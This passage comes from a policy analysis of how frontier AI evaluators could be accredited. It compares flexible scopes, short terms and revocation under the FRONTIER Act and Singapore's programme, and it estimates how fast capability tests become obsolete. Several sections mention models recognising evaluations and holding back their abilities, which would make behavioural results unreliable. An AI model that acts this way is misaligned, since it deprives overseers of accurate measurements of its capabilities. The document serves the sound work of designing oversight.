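Fellgate finds that models do better when they can work for 20 hours instead of two. Allowing the extra time is a new elicitation technique, but it fits easily within the flexible scope because it resembles widening the range of a measurement. Under the fixed scope, Fellgate would have to revise procedure CY-03 again and submit another application.

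Fine-tuning is a harder case. Fellgate would train the model further on examples of successful attacks before testing it, to see what a well-resourced attacker might achieve. This requires different access and skills, and the model it tests is no longer quite the one the public will get. INAB counts every part of the process as technique, from preparing the sample to detecting the result, and a significant change in any part needs its approval. Fine-tuning looks like sample preparation, so it would probably fall outside the flexible scope.

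UKAS may offer a way round this. It allows a laboratory to develop a new method if the laboratory has already demonstrated competence in each of the method's key components, and in designing and validating methods. UKAS intended this for laboratories that receive unusual samples from research and development and may need a method only once. A frontier evaluator is in a similar position. If UKAS's assessors had watched Fellgate fine-tune a model at the initial assessment, Fellgate could later combine fine-tuning with new tasks and scaffolds. An evaluator should therefore ask assessors to examine as many components as possible at the start, including some it doesn't yet need, which would make the first assessment more expensive but the scope last longer.

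### Where a new measurement principle begins

The case for flexible scopes depends heavily on how accreditation bodies apply the limit on new measurement principles. Under ILAC's guideline, a testing laboratory's freedom to adopt, develop and modify methods does not extend to such principles. In Accredia's example, a laboratory with a flexible scope for metals in water by atomic absorption cannot use that scope to introduce a method based on inductively coupled plasma. It would be testing for the same metals in the same water, but with a technique that Accredia has not assessed. ANSI's *Flexible Scope of Accreditation* describes a similar exclusion at ANAB, for methodologies and technologies that ANAB has not already assessed.

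A Luxembourg accreditation document on Portail Qualité defines a measurement principle as the physical, chemical or biological phenomenon on which a test is based, and a method as the logical organisation of the operations. A chemist can usually tell the two apart, but the definition of a measurement principle does not transfer neatly to language models. The nearest equivalent is probably the kind of evidence from which an evaluator infers a capability.

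On that reading, one could argue that question-and-answer tests and agent tasks share a principle, because in both the evaluator gives the model an input, observes what it does and infers what it is able to do. If an accreditation body had accepted this argument and written a scope for "controlled observation of model behaviour", an evaluator accredited for multiple-choice tests in early 2023 could have moved to tests in simulated networks without further approval.

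An evaluator that moves from multiple-choice tests to agent tasks should need a fresh assessment. A multiple-choice test measures whether a model can recognise a correct answer, and its main errors come from guessing, bad answer keys and questions that the model saw in training. An agent task measures whether the model can carry out a long series of actions, and errors come from broken environments, weak scaffolds, attempts that end too early and unintended routes to the answer. Staff who can write good questions may not know how to build a network or contain a model that is attacking it. ILAC excludes new competences, as well as new principles, from the changes a laboratory may make under its existing accreditation, and BELAC requires its own involvement when an activity needs a new general competence. The evaluator should therefore need a fresh assessment even if both kinds of test relied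 on the same principle.

The move to agent tasks is a difficult case for supporters of flexible scopes. It was a far larger change than any new task set or scaffold, and a flexible scope granted in early 2023 would not have covered it.

Moving from observing a model's behaviour to inspecting its internals is a clearer case. Researchers examine the numerical activity inside the network, for instance to find out whether the model has information it does not reveal in its answers. This work produces a different kind of evidence, requires access to the model's weights or activations, and calls for skills that few people who are good at building hacking tasks also have. An evaluator would have to apply for an extension under any of these rules. It might need one urgently, because inspecting internals is most valuable when a model may be recognising tests and holding back, which is also when behavioural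 results are least reliable.

Mixed methods are harder to classify. An evaluator might alter a model's internal activity so that it is less likely to treat a task as a test, and then score its behaviour as usual. The evidence is still behavioural, so ILAC's wording might permit the change, while INAB's broad idea of technique would probably exclude it. An evaluator might also replace the staff who read the records of attempts with another AI model. INAB excludes changes from manual to automated systems, even when the technique stays the same. But *Flexible Scopes* (2025), from the American accreditation body PJLA, lists a calibration laboratory replacing a manual process with an automated one as an example of what a flexible scope allows.

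Accreditation bodies also disagree about how to treat a fast-moving field. INAB excludes whole-genome sequencing from flexible scopes "at present", while UKAS encourages flexible scopes for laboratories with a large range of genomic tests because those laboratories change so quickly. Two equally competent evaluators could therefore have very different freedom to change their methods because they applied in different countries. But the disagreement also shows that accreditation bodies can set suitable limits for AI evaluators under the existing international rules.

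Evaluators could not make the scope of their accreditation as broad as they liked. Accredia refuses scopes such as "chemical parameters" or "contaminants" and asks for narrower families such as metals. By analogy, "dangerous capabilities" would be too broad for an AI evaluator, but "exploitation of software vulnerabilities" would be about right. Accredia also excludes methods that depend on the operator's particular skill in each determination, such as growing cultures in microbiology. Expert red teaming, in which a skilled person improvises attacks on a model, seems to depend on skill in a similar way.

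Supporters can reply that the limit is reasonable, because an accreditation body should look at a new kind of evidence before vouching for it, and changes this large are much rarer than new scaffolds. EA allows a scope to combine fixed and flexible parts, so Fellgate could keep its flexible scope for network trials and add a fixed entry for one method of inspecting internals. It would still have to file an occasional large application, but it would avoid dozens of small ones.

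The waiting periods are harder to defend. Accredia grants a testing laboratory a flexible scope for a technique only after the laboratory has held fixed accreditation for that technique for at least two years. ANAB requires one full accreditation cycle. INAB accepts applications after the first successful surveillance visit and needs at least six months' notice to arrange the assessment. An evaluator accredited under Accredia's rules in December 2026 would have a fixed scope until at least December 2028 and would face the problems that a flexible scope is supposed to solve.

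UKAS and BELAC are more accommodating. UKAS may start a new applicant on a fixed scope and review some examples of changes before adding flexibility, but its policy sets no minimum period. BELAC normally expects accreditation on a fixed scope first, but accepts well-documented exceptions. An accreditation programme for AI evaluators would need to follow the approach of these two bodies. Even then, an application might be refused because of risk. EA tells its members to consider how familiar they are with an activity, and warns that the competence needed for new and emerging activities may not be fully known yet. UKAS takes the maturity of the market into account. An accreditation body could reasonably read these rules as grounds for refusing flexibility to AI evaluators, even though they need it most.

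### Permission to change and a duty to change

A flexible scope lets an evaluator replace its methods but does little to ensure that it notices when they need replacing. EA's procedures mostly cover what happens when a customer requests something the laboratory has not done before. In chemistry, that is often the right trigger for changing methods, because the substance being measured, such as cadmium, does not change. A frontier AI evaluator's customer, however, may request the same test as last time for a model on which that test no longer works.

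BELAC expects laboratories to adopt the latest version of a published method within a reasonable time. That helps only when someone publishes revisions, and evaluators develop most dangerous-capability tests themselves. ISO/IEC 17025 also requires a laboratory to monitor the validity of its results, and an assessor could cite that requirement to ask why Fellgate was still using tasks that every model solves.

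An accreditation body that wanted to vouch for an evaluator's ability to change its methods would have to make this duty explicit. It could require Fellgate to review its methods whenever a developer releases a more capable model, and to name in advance the signs that a method has failed. These might include a model solving more than 90% of the tasks, or a rival evaluator getting much better performance from the same model. Fellgate would record every review, including those that led to no change, so that assessors could see what it had considered, though the records might not show them whether its judgment was good.

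EA also forbids accreditation bodies and laboratories to suggest that a flexible scope shows greater competence than a fixed one. So if people most need to know how well an evaluator can adapt its methods, they could not simply infer this from its type of scope.

### What a foreign reader can learn from a broad scope

Suppose an official in Canada receives Fellgate's report on a model. She can learn from the flexible scope that UKAS considers Fellgate competent to run automated trials of hacking ability, but not which tasks Fellgate used, how many attempts it allowed or whether its scaffold was good. Critics can fairly object that she has to trust the judgment of assessors she has never met about a process she cannot see, and that the fixed scope at least identified a particular procedure.

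However, the fixed scope would not have helped her much, because "Procedure CY-03, revision 4" means nothing to someone who does not have the procedure. EA observes that users already struggle with long, technical scopes and that a more generic description might help them. UKAS's *Standardised Accreditation Scope Terms* (2026) describes an effort to use the same terms across all its scopes so that readers can compare them. This would matter more for AI evaluators if other accreditation bodies adopted the same terms.

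The official can also consult the list of current methods, which should be at least as detailed as a fixed scope. She needs the list as it stood on the day of the test, because Fellgate may have changed its scaffold twice since then. BELAC requires the list to show when each activity came under accreditation, and Accredia makes medical laboratories keep old versions for at least four years. Fellgate could solve most of the problem by stating in its report which version of the list applied, how many attempts it made and which scaffold it used.

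In Europe, EA's members must treat reports from laboratories with flexible scopes as equally reliable, provided that the scopes follow EA's requirements. That obligation does not bind a Canadian regulator. EA's rules would also probably let an evaluator withhold its list for security reasons. The official would then have little more than a broad description, unless Fellgate showed her the list in confidence.

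## The case for short terms, event-triggered review and revocation

Even with a flexible scope, an evaluator that fails to notice that a test has stopped working keeps its accreditation until an assessor finds the problem, which may take a year or more. Supporters of short terms want approval to expire after a year or less, or an authority to reopen it whenever something important changes. In either case, the evaluator would have to show again that its methods work.

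The main argument for short terms is that accrediting an evaluator of frontier models until 2030 means guessing which staff will stay, what access developers will allow, what the models will be able to do and which methods researchers will have invented. Assessing the evaluator's ability to adapt improves the guess but leaves it uncertain, because an evaluator that adapts quickly in 2026 may do so thanks to three or four people, any of whom a developer could hire away.

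Letting an accreditation expire is also easier than withdrawing it. To withdraw it, the accreditation body has to find a fault, document it and be ready to defend its decision. If the accreditation expires, the evaluator has to produce the evidence for renewing it. Faults in dangerous-capability tests are hard to prove from outside, because a weak test of a dangerous model can give the same low score as a good test of a harmless one.

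If a method is equally likely to fail at any time between two technical checks, the average wait before an assessor could discover the failure is half the interval. Under NATA's 2018 procedures, technical assessors' visits could be 36 months apart, which makes the average wait 18 months. A full technical check every year would reduce it to six months, which is still longer than the gap between many frontier releases. Event-triggered review could be quicker if somebody notices the event and has a duty to act on it.

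Short terms might also let accreditation begin sooner. People who want to wait for settled methods fear that a premature approval could do harm, but a mistaken approval does less harm if it lasts six months instead of four years. An accreditation body could also give a new evaluator a flexible scope for a short trial period, instead of making it wait two years, as Accredia would.

Developers are about to hire auditors without any such scheme. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. They settled the deadline with the Trump administration's AI task force on 3 December. The accord is nonbinding, according to Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A2LA takes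 five months on average to accredit an ordinary laboratory, so these auditors could not get normal accreditation before they start. They might be able to get provisional approval early in 2027.

### How long an approval lasts and how long a finding lasts

Arguments about expiry often fail to distinguish an evaluator's approval, which is a judgment about the organisation, from its findings, which are judgments about a model. Either can go out of date while the other is still sound.

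Suppose an accreditation body approves Fellgate, the fictional evaluator of hacking ability, for 12 months from January 2027. In March, Fellgate reports that a model cannot break into a company network without human help.

| What happens next | Fellgate's approval | Fellgate's March finding |
|---|---|---|
| In May, the developer gives the model a web browser and a longer memory | Unaffected | Lapses, because Fellgate tested a different system |
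| In June, Fellgate's head of methods and two senior testers leave | Needs review | Stands |
| In August, a rival publishes a scaffold with which the same model does break in | Needs review if Fellgate should have found something similar | Lapses |
| In October, Fellgate discovers that newer models recognise its simulated network as a test | Stands if Fellgate promptly replaces the network | Doubtful until Fellgate has rechecked its March records |
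| In January 2028, the 12 months end | Expires unless the accreditation body renews it | Stands if the conditions of the test still hold |

In August, attackers can do more with the model than they could in March, although neither the model nor Fellgate has changed. A rule that ended findings only when the developer altered the model would not account for this.

An approval and a finding can go out of date at different times, and confusing the two can lead to serious mistakes. A buyer might see that Fellgate's approval is current and assume that the March finding is too. A regulator might reopen approvals after events that affect only findings. With ten evaluators and six developers each releasing three models a year, reopening every approval after every release would require 180 reviews a year. If a release called only for new findings, the accreditation body would have no extra reviews,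 and the evaluators would test the new models as they would have anyway.

### Singapore's 12-month accreditation

Singapore has the most concrete scheme with a short term. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's media regulator, will run it. According to Singapore's economic development agency (EDB, 2026), the foundation was responding to a shortage of technical testers and the lack of a clear definition of a qualified testing firm.

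Accreditation under the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* is valid for 12 months, after which a firm must apply for renewal. The foundation requires renewal to let firms demonstrate that they are still competent as the market evolves, and to take account of any changes to its own scope or standards. With a four-year cycle, an accreditation body that raises its standards has to arrange a transition for the laboratories it has already accredited, or wait for their cycles to end.

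The foundation will check a firm's testing services against guidelines such as the regulator's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It will also assess the firm's track record and commitment to doing business in Singapore, its finances, its readiness and capacity to operate, and whether its declared business matches what it can do. Only the check on testing services is mainly about technical skill. The published criteria do not include a plan for keeping methods current, so the foundation would mostly rely on reviewing the firm again after a year.

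A year may be short enough for the systems these firms test. The programme is for companies that test generative AI applications. The foundation's existing testing sandbox gives an idea of the work, with recent cases including a chatbot for junior doctors at Changi General Hospital and a tool that matches people to jobs (AI Verify Foundation, 2026). A firm could be very good at finding wrong clinical advice but unable to build a simulated company network and get a frontier model to attack it.

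The foundation warns buyers that an assessment covers only an agreed scope at the time of evaluation. It doesn't cover later changes and updates, emergent risks, differences in how a customer deploys the system, or problems that arise when the system is connected to others. The approval therefore lasts for a term, but the test result describes the system only as it was when tested. If a hospital's chatbot supplier updates the underlying model in the second month, the hospital has to decide for itself whether it needs another test.

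The foundation planned to open the programme in the third quarter of 2026. At the end of August its web page still listed the programme as expected to open, and it was still working out the scope with industry, so it had presumably accredited nobody by then. In May it had named six interested organisations: AIDX, Asenion, Knovel Engineering, PwC, Resaro and Vulcan. All except PwC had tested applications in the latest round of the sandbox. Even if the foundation accredited its first firm in September, no firm would need to renew before September 2027.

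It is therefore too early to know whether renewal will be a serious test. NVLAP's yearly renewals, for example, do not always involve a visit. The foundation has another reason to go easy on firms. It offers to introduce customers to the firms it accredits, and it might find it awkward to refuse renewal to one it has been recommending.

### The FRONTIER Act's licences

American legislators have proposed a stricter system with no fixed term. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Department of Commerce license "independent verification organizations", or verifiers. A verifier would have a wider job than an evaluator. It would judge whether a developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate against catastrophic risk, and it could subcontract dangerous-capability tests to a specialist. Developers would have to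 hire a verifier only if they had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

An applicant would have to submit a plan setting out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and how it will keep them current with changes in frontier model development. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate. Unlike the Singapore criteria, the bill would therefore require evidence at the start that the applicant can adapt.

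The Under Secretary would then have to revoke the licence on finding any of the following:

- The verifier's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The verifier departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- A model that it verified falls short on safety. The verifier keeps its licence if it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer's failure to carry out that remedy was to blame.
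- The "evolution of technology renders the IVO's methods obsolete" for verifying that a developer has acceptably reduced catastrophic risk.
- The verifier has failed to meet its other obligations.

Making obsolescence alone a ground for revocation departs from ordinary accreditation, because a verifier could follow all its procedures and still lose its licence.

Neither the bill's licensing rules nor its section on verifiers' duties sets an expiry date for a licence. The Under Secretary could probably add one by regulation, under a general power to make rules that the licensing system reasonably needs. Otherwise a licence would last until someone made one of the six findings. If nobody in the department checked, an outdated verifier could keep its licence longer than any accreditation cycle would allow.

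The FRONTIER Act is much more exact about findings. A verifier would decide how often to report on a developer, with a minimum of once every six months. If it determined between reports that new information, emergent capabilities or changes to a model had made an earlier finding invalid, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer. The developer would then have seven days to send the verifier a description of its response, and the verifier another seven to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The developer would have to send its response and that opinion to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the report, so the whole exchange would take at most 28 days from the verifier's determination.

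Developers could keep a model on the market during those four weeks unless the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or to check whether a result could be reproduced.

This timetable has a gap because the seven days start only when the verifier makes its determination, however long after the event that prompted it. If a rival published a much better scaffold in August, the verifier could wait until its next regular report in December to examine it without missing the seven-day deadline. The bill would work better if it also required verifiers to re-examine their findings within a set time after specified outside events, such as a large improvement in elicitation.

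Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers and letting them improve their methods instead of fixing one test in law. The Foundation for American Innovation favours leaving the licensing criteria to Commerce while specialists do the assessing. But developers would choose their own verifiers, so competition could also reward leniency. The bill would counter this by revoking the licence of a verifier that missed a serious problem. Much of the deterrence would have to come from that threat, because a verifier licensed at the time of an assessment would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

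The bill has not advanced far. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced with three sponsors from each party and referred to House committees on 23 July. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, published a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised to release the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised act as the least prescriptive of three serious federal bills on frontier AI. The revised act still relies on independent verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July bill, had not formally joined the new one by 4 December.

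The revision may have changed the licensing rules, so the July text is best read as a detailed design. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless Congress enacts it first. Any successor with the same timetable would also start slowly, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first suitable one received a licence.

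### Findings that carry their own conditions

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) focus on keeping individual audit findings current. The paper's many contributors, who do not necessarily endorse every claim, include people from METR, Apollo Research and several universities. They propose that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims with deep access to confidential information. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because developers change models and the software around them, and users change how they behave. They want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

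Fellgate's March finding might have four such conditions:

- The public version of the model has no web browser.
- It has the same safety training as the version Fellgate tested.
- Users cannot run it on one task for more than 20 hours.
- Nobody has published a scaffold that gets substantially better results.

The developer could monitor the browser and the time limit automatically and send Fellgate an alert when either changed. A change in safety training would be harder for Fellgate to detect without the developer's help. To check the scaffold, someone would have to read new research and probably run an experiment. The word "automatically" is therefore optimistic for some of these conditions.

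Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. New releases and serious incidents would trigger separate reviews, while software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as a system's configuration. This is a sensible way to limit the work, but it requires developers to cooperate long after the first test. Evaluators had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, far less than the continuous access this monitoring would need.

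The proposal also has four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the developer tells them. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1 and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They do not think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet. A finding at level 1 presumably rests on more assumptions that the auditor cannot check, so those assumptions may stop holding without the auditor knowing.

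They recommend approving the auditors themselves through an accreditation programme with tiered certifications and endorsements for particular specialities. A small team of hackers could then earn an endorsement for cyber tests without knowing any biology. Tiers would also give an authority a milder sanction than revocation. Moving an evaluator down a tier for using an old scaffold might be quicker than ending its business.

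Brundage and colleagues separately propose that policymakers create an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It could hold auditors to account by revoking their accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also want it to innovate as fast as the private sector, which may conflict with the need for government approval. If officials took a year to approve each revision, the standards could fall behind much as a fixed scope would. To avoid this, the government would have to approve broad principles and leave the technical detail to the new body.

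AVERI, Brundage's organisation, has supported the FRONTIER Act. Nat Purser, its director of US policy, praised the July bill's "strong auditing provisions" in remarks carried by Capitol Releases, while hoping for further improvements.

### What frequent review costs

A 12-month term requires four times as many full assessments as a four-year cycle. A large accounting firm can give the paperwork to a compliance department. At a non-profit with 20 staff, the people who run the tests would probably also have to prepare for the assessment. Singapore's programme charges no application or accreditation fees, which helps, but staff time is likely to be the larger cost for a small evaluator.

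The FRONTIER Act could be hard on small specialists too. A subcontractor would have to meet all of the verifier's obligations for the work it took on, including the rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. Some of the best evaluators might decide this was not worth the trouble. The drafters seem to have seen the risk, since the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on verifiers' capacity and on barriers to entering the market.

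Supporters can reply that a short term does not have to involve a complete assessment every time. An evaluator's rules on impartiality and record-keeping do not go out of date when a developer releases a model, so assessors could leave them on a four-year cycle and review only the technical methods each year. ISO/IEC 17011 already allows this, although accreditation bodies often do the reverse and send specialists less frequently than lead assessors. Yearly technical reviews would still need assessors who understand frontier models, and such people are scarce.

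A short term could also interrupt an evaluator's work. If Fellgate's approval ends on 31 December and it starts testing a model on 20 December, the developer may not know whether the report will count. A fairly easy solution is to let an approval cover any test that begins before it expires, provided the evaluator finishes within, say, two months. An evaluator would still find it harder to sign a three-year lease or hire permanent staff if it might lose its approval each December.

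Foreign authorities would have more to check. A Canadian official who reads Fellgate's report would need to know whether Fellgate had a valid approval on the day of the test, and whether the finding still held when she read it. She could check the approval in minutes if there were a public register with dates. She would also need a notice from Fellgate whenever a condition of the finding failed. She might well prefer a four-year certificate because it is simpler, but it would be simpler because she would not be told about changes that affect whether she should rely on the report.

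She would also have to decide whether to trust the authority that granted approval. A licence from the US Commerce Department would be an American government decision, and the AI Verify Foundation promises only its own recognition. The international recognition arrangement would not automatically cover either. An accreditation body that has already signed the arrangement could avoid this problem by offering short terms itself.

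### Who decides that a method is obsolete

Under the July bill, the Under Secretary would decide, and expert panels on particular risks would give advice. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that a single line in the definitions section creates this official, on whom much of the bill depends. Under that line, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary. A verifier that reported serious danger in a politically important company's model would therefore depend for its licence on an official who might not welcome the report. With short terms, this pressure could return at every renewal. An independent body like the one Brundage and colleagues propose would be safer in this respect, especially if it published its reasons and evaluators could appeal.

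The word "obsolete" is also ambiguous. When the best models solve all of Fellgate's tasks, the test still correctly shows that they can hack. It is more dangerous if a low score no longer indicates low ability, either because Fellgate's scaffold is poor or because the model recognises the test. The bill's wording helps because it ties obsolescence to the purpose of verifying that risk is acceptably low, so the existence of a newer method would not be enough to make a test obsolete.

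The people best able to judge have interests of their own. A rival evaluator would gain customers if Fellgate lost its approval, and a developer might like to be rid of a strict evaluator. Fellgate would have good reason to keep quiet about problems, because announcing that models had started to recognise its simulated network could give the Under Secretary grounds to revoke its licence.

Better drafting could solve part of this last problem. If a model turns out to be unsafe, the July bill protects a verifier that had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. Its clause on obsolete methods has no similar protection. Legislators could add one for a verifier that discovers a failure in its own method and promptly tells the authority, before anyone else exposes it. To qualify, the verifier would also have to withdraw the affected findings and replace the method within a set period.

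Supporters can also make the decision depend less on judgment by attaching conditions to approvals as well as to findings. For example, an accreditation body could agree with Fellgate to reopen Fellgate's approval if two other evaluators tested the same open-weight model and both got success rates far above the range Fellgate had reported. An experiment would then settle much of what experts might otherwise argue about for months. The other evaluators would have to disclose enough for Fellgate to repeat their work.

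No list of conditions for triggering a review will cover everything. An accreditation body that wrote one in early 2023 for multiple-choice tests might have included high scores and leaked questions but missed the possibility that models would soon act through tools for hours at a time. A fixed expiry date would still have forced a review. It also protects against an authority that is too busy or too timid to act on its own conditions. The case for combining expiry dates with triggered reviews is therefore stronger than the case for either alone, although the right length for the term depends on how quickly evaluation methods fail.

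## How quickly an evaluation method goes out of date

People who favour waiting, flexible scopes or short terms disagree about four factual questions: how fast evaluation methods go out of date, whether assessors can tell if an evaluator will adapt, how accreditation has fared in other fast-changing fields, and whether an evaluator's competence is already out of date by the time foreign authorities recognise it. The question about methods comes first because the right length for the accreditation cycle depends on the answer. If a good test of hacking ability stayed useful for ten years, a four-year cycle would do little harm.

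### How often developers release new models

METR publishes estimates of how long a task each leading model can complete, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes a dated log of the models it has added. The log gives a rough record of the pace of releases. Its entries for three leading developers between August 2025 and May 2026 include these main models:

| Developer | Model and date METR added it | Days between entries |
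|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 (6 August 2025), Sonnet 4.5 (30 September), Opus 4.5 (19 December), Opus 4.6 (20 February 2026), Mythos Preview (8 May) | 55, 80, 63, 77 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (6 August 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November), GPT-5.2 (4 February 2026), GPT-5.3-Codex (20 February), GPT-5.4 (10 April) | 105, 77, 16, 49 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (3 February 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro (15 April) | 71 |

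The median of the nine gaps is 71 days. At that pace, one developer would release about 20 models during a four-year accreditation cycle. For the three developers combined, the median gap between consecutive dates in the log is 30 days.

METR adds a model only after testing it, so its dates lag behind the releases by varying amounts. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 2.5 months after Opus 4.5, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), but they are 63 days apart in the log. METR also skips some models. It lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models it had not yet measured, so developers were probably releasing models more often than the table suggests, at least in the spring of 2026.

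METR says that one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. If a new model arrives every 30 days, testing them all would take a team a quarter to half of its time, not counting the time needed to build new tasks.

Models also change between releases. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the newer version had the same name but did better. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which UK AISI published in May 2026, reports that the newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. An evaluator that tested only the earlier version would have underestimated the newer one.

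A new model does not by itself make a test obsolete, however. A test of hacking ability can work for several generations of models if its hardest tasks are difficult enough.

### How long a set of tasks lasts

METR's measurements can help estimate when a set of tasks will become too easy to measure new models. METR times skilled people on most of its tasks, runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its chance of success on the curve is 50%. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, so METR would expect it to succeed about half the time on software tasks that take an expert that long. The model usually finishes much sooner.

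METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and found that the best models' horizon had doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Recent growth has been faster. UK AISI calculates from METR's results that the 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes four times in five, has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. For its own cyber tasks, UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which it reported on afterwards, were well above even the faster trend.

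If the hardest tasks in a set are *R* times as long as the best model's current horizon, and the horizon doubles every *D* months, models will reach the hardest tasks after *D* × log₂ *R* months. An evaluator that doubles the length of its hardest tasks gains only *D* more months, or about four at the recent rate. Longer tasks also cost more to build and to try out on human experts.

METR's tasks provide a check on this formula. METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in early 2026. GPT-5's horizon was about a seventh of that in August 2025. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, the best models should have taken nearly 12 months to reach 16 hours, but they took nine. METR posted its warning about the 16-hour limit on 8 May 2026, the day it added Mythos Preview.

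By then METR had been using the enlarged set for little more than three months. METR (2026) explained in a February progress report that it had enlarged the set because most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. On 5 March Cotra, who works at METR, was already calling the new version nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. An official could not have told from that result whether the model could do less than a day's work or more than a week's.

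Specialists have also found it hard to predict how long a test will stay useful. In mid-January Cotra forecast that the best model would have a horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Seven weeks later she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. An accreditation body that set a review date by forecasting when a test would stop being useful could easily make the same mistake.

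In November, more than six months after METR's warning, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR may have used some of the new tasks privately before November, but it is one of the most experienced evaluators in the field, and smaller ones would probably take longer to update their tests.

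UK AISI has had a similar experience with its self-contained cyber tasks. In mid-2025 the best models could complete tasks that take an expert a little over an hour, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December. The longest task in the set would take an expert 12 hours, so the set seemed hard enough to measure much more capable models. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks lasting eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth too once UK AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process. Without that limit, success rates are so high that UK AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

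Some older tests lasted longer and were still useful after about 18 months. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of UK AISI's software tasks that take a person an hour or more, rising to just over 40% by mid-2025. On cyber tasks for someone with less than a year's experience, the average success rate rose from about 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025.

A test can also stop being useful for comparing models with human experts long before it becomes too easy for the models. In early 2024, only a few months after UK AISI started testing, models began to outscore biologists with PhDs on its open-ended biology questions. The biologists scored only about 38%, so a score 60% higher than theirs would be about 61%, which leaves room to tell a better model from a worse one. The evaluator could keep the questions but would need a new way to explain what the score means for the risk.

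### How reliable these measurements are

The horizon estimates are uncertain. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had reduced the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. The results had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as the tasks became too easy for the models.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), is more reassuring about the doubling time. METR often has only a few human attempts at a task, and sometimes only a guess at how long it takes. Plausible errors in these human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time, which matters more for estimating how fast tests age, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more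 skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two. A model's horizon therefore grows from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. If cyber tasks follow the same pattern, a set of short tasks would become too easy sooner than expected from the formula.

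The writer Ramez Naam has a more basic objection. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If he is right, a model that completes every task in a cyber test might still be much less useful to a real attacker than its score suggests. But this would not make the tests last longer. An evaluator would still need harder tasks to tell the best models apart, and would also need more realistic ones.

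### How much the set-up changes the result

An evaluator can have good tasks and still get a misleading result if it uses last year's scaffold. On SWE-bench, a public collection of software-engineering problems, UK AISI compared the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the strongest model in the best scaffold built by outside developers at each point in time. The difference was greatest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. In the past, a newly released model in a minimal scaffold did not match the previous generation's model in the best one, so an evaluator with a poor scaffold could have been a generation behind without knowing it.

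The gap has narrowed since. Scaffolds may matter less now that models are better at planning on their own, but UK AISI cannot rule out other explanations. SWE-bench problems may now be too easy to show a difference, or scaffold developers may not have caught up with the newest models.

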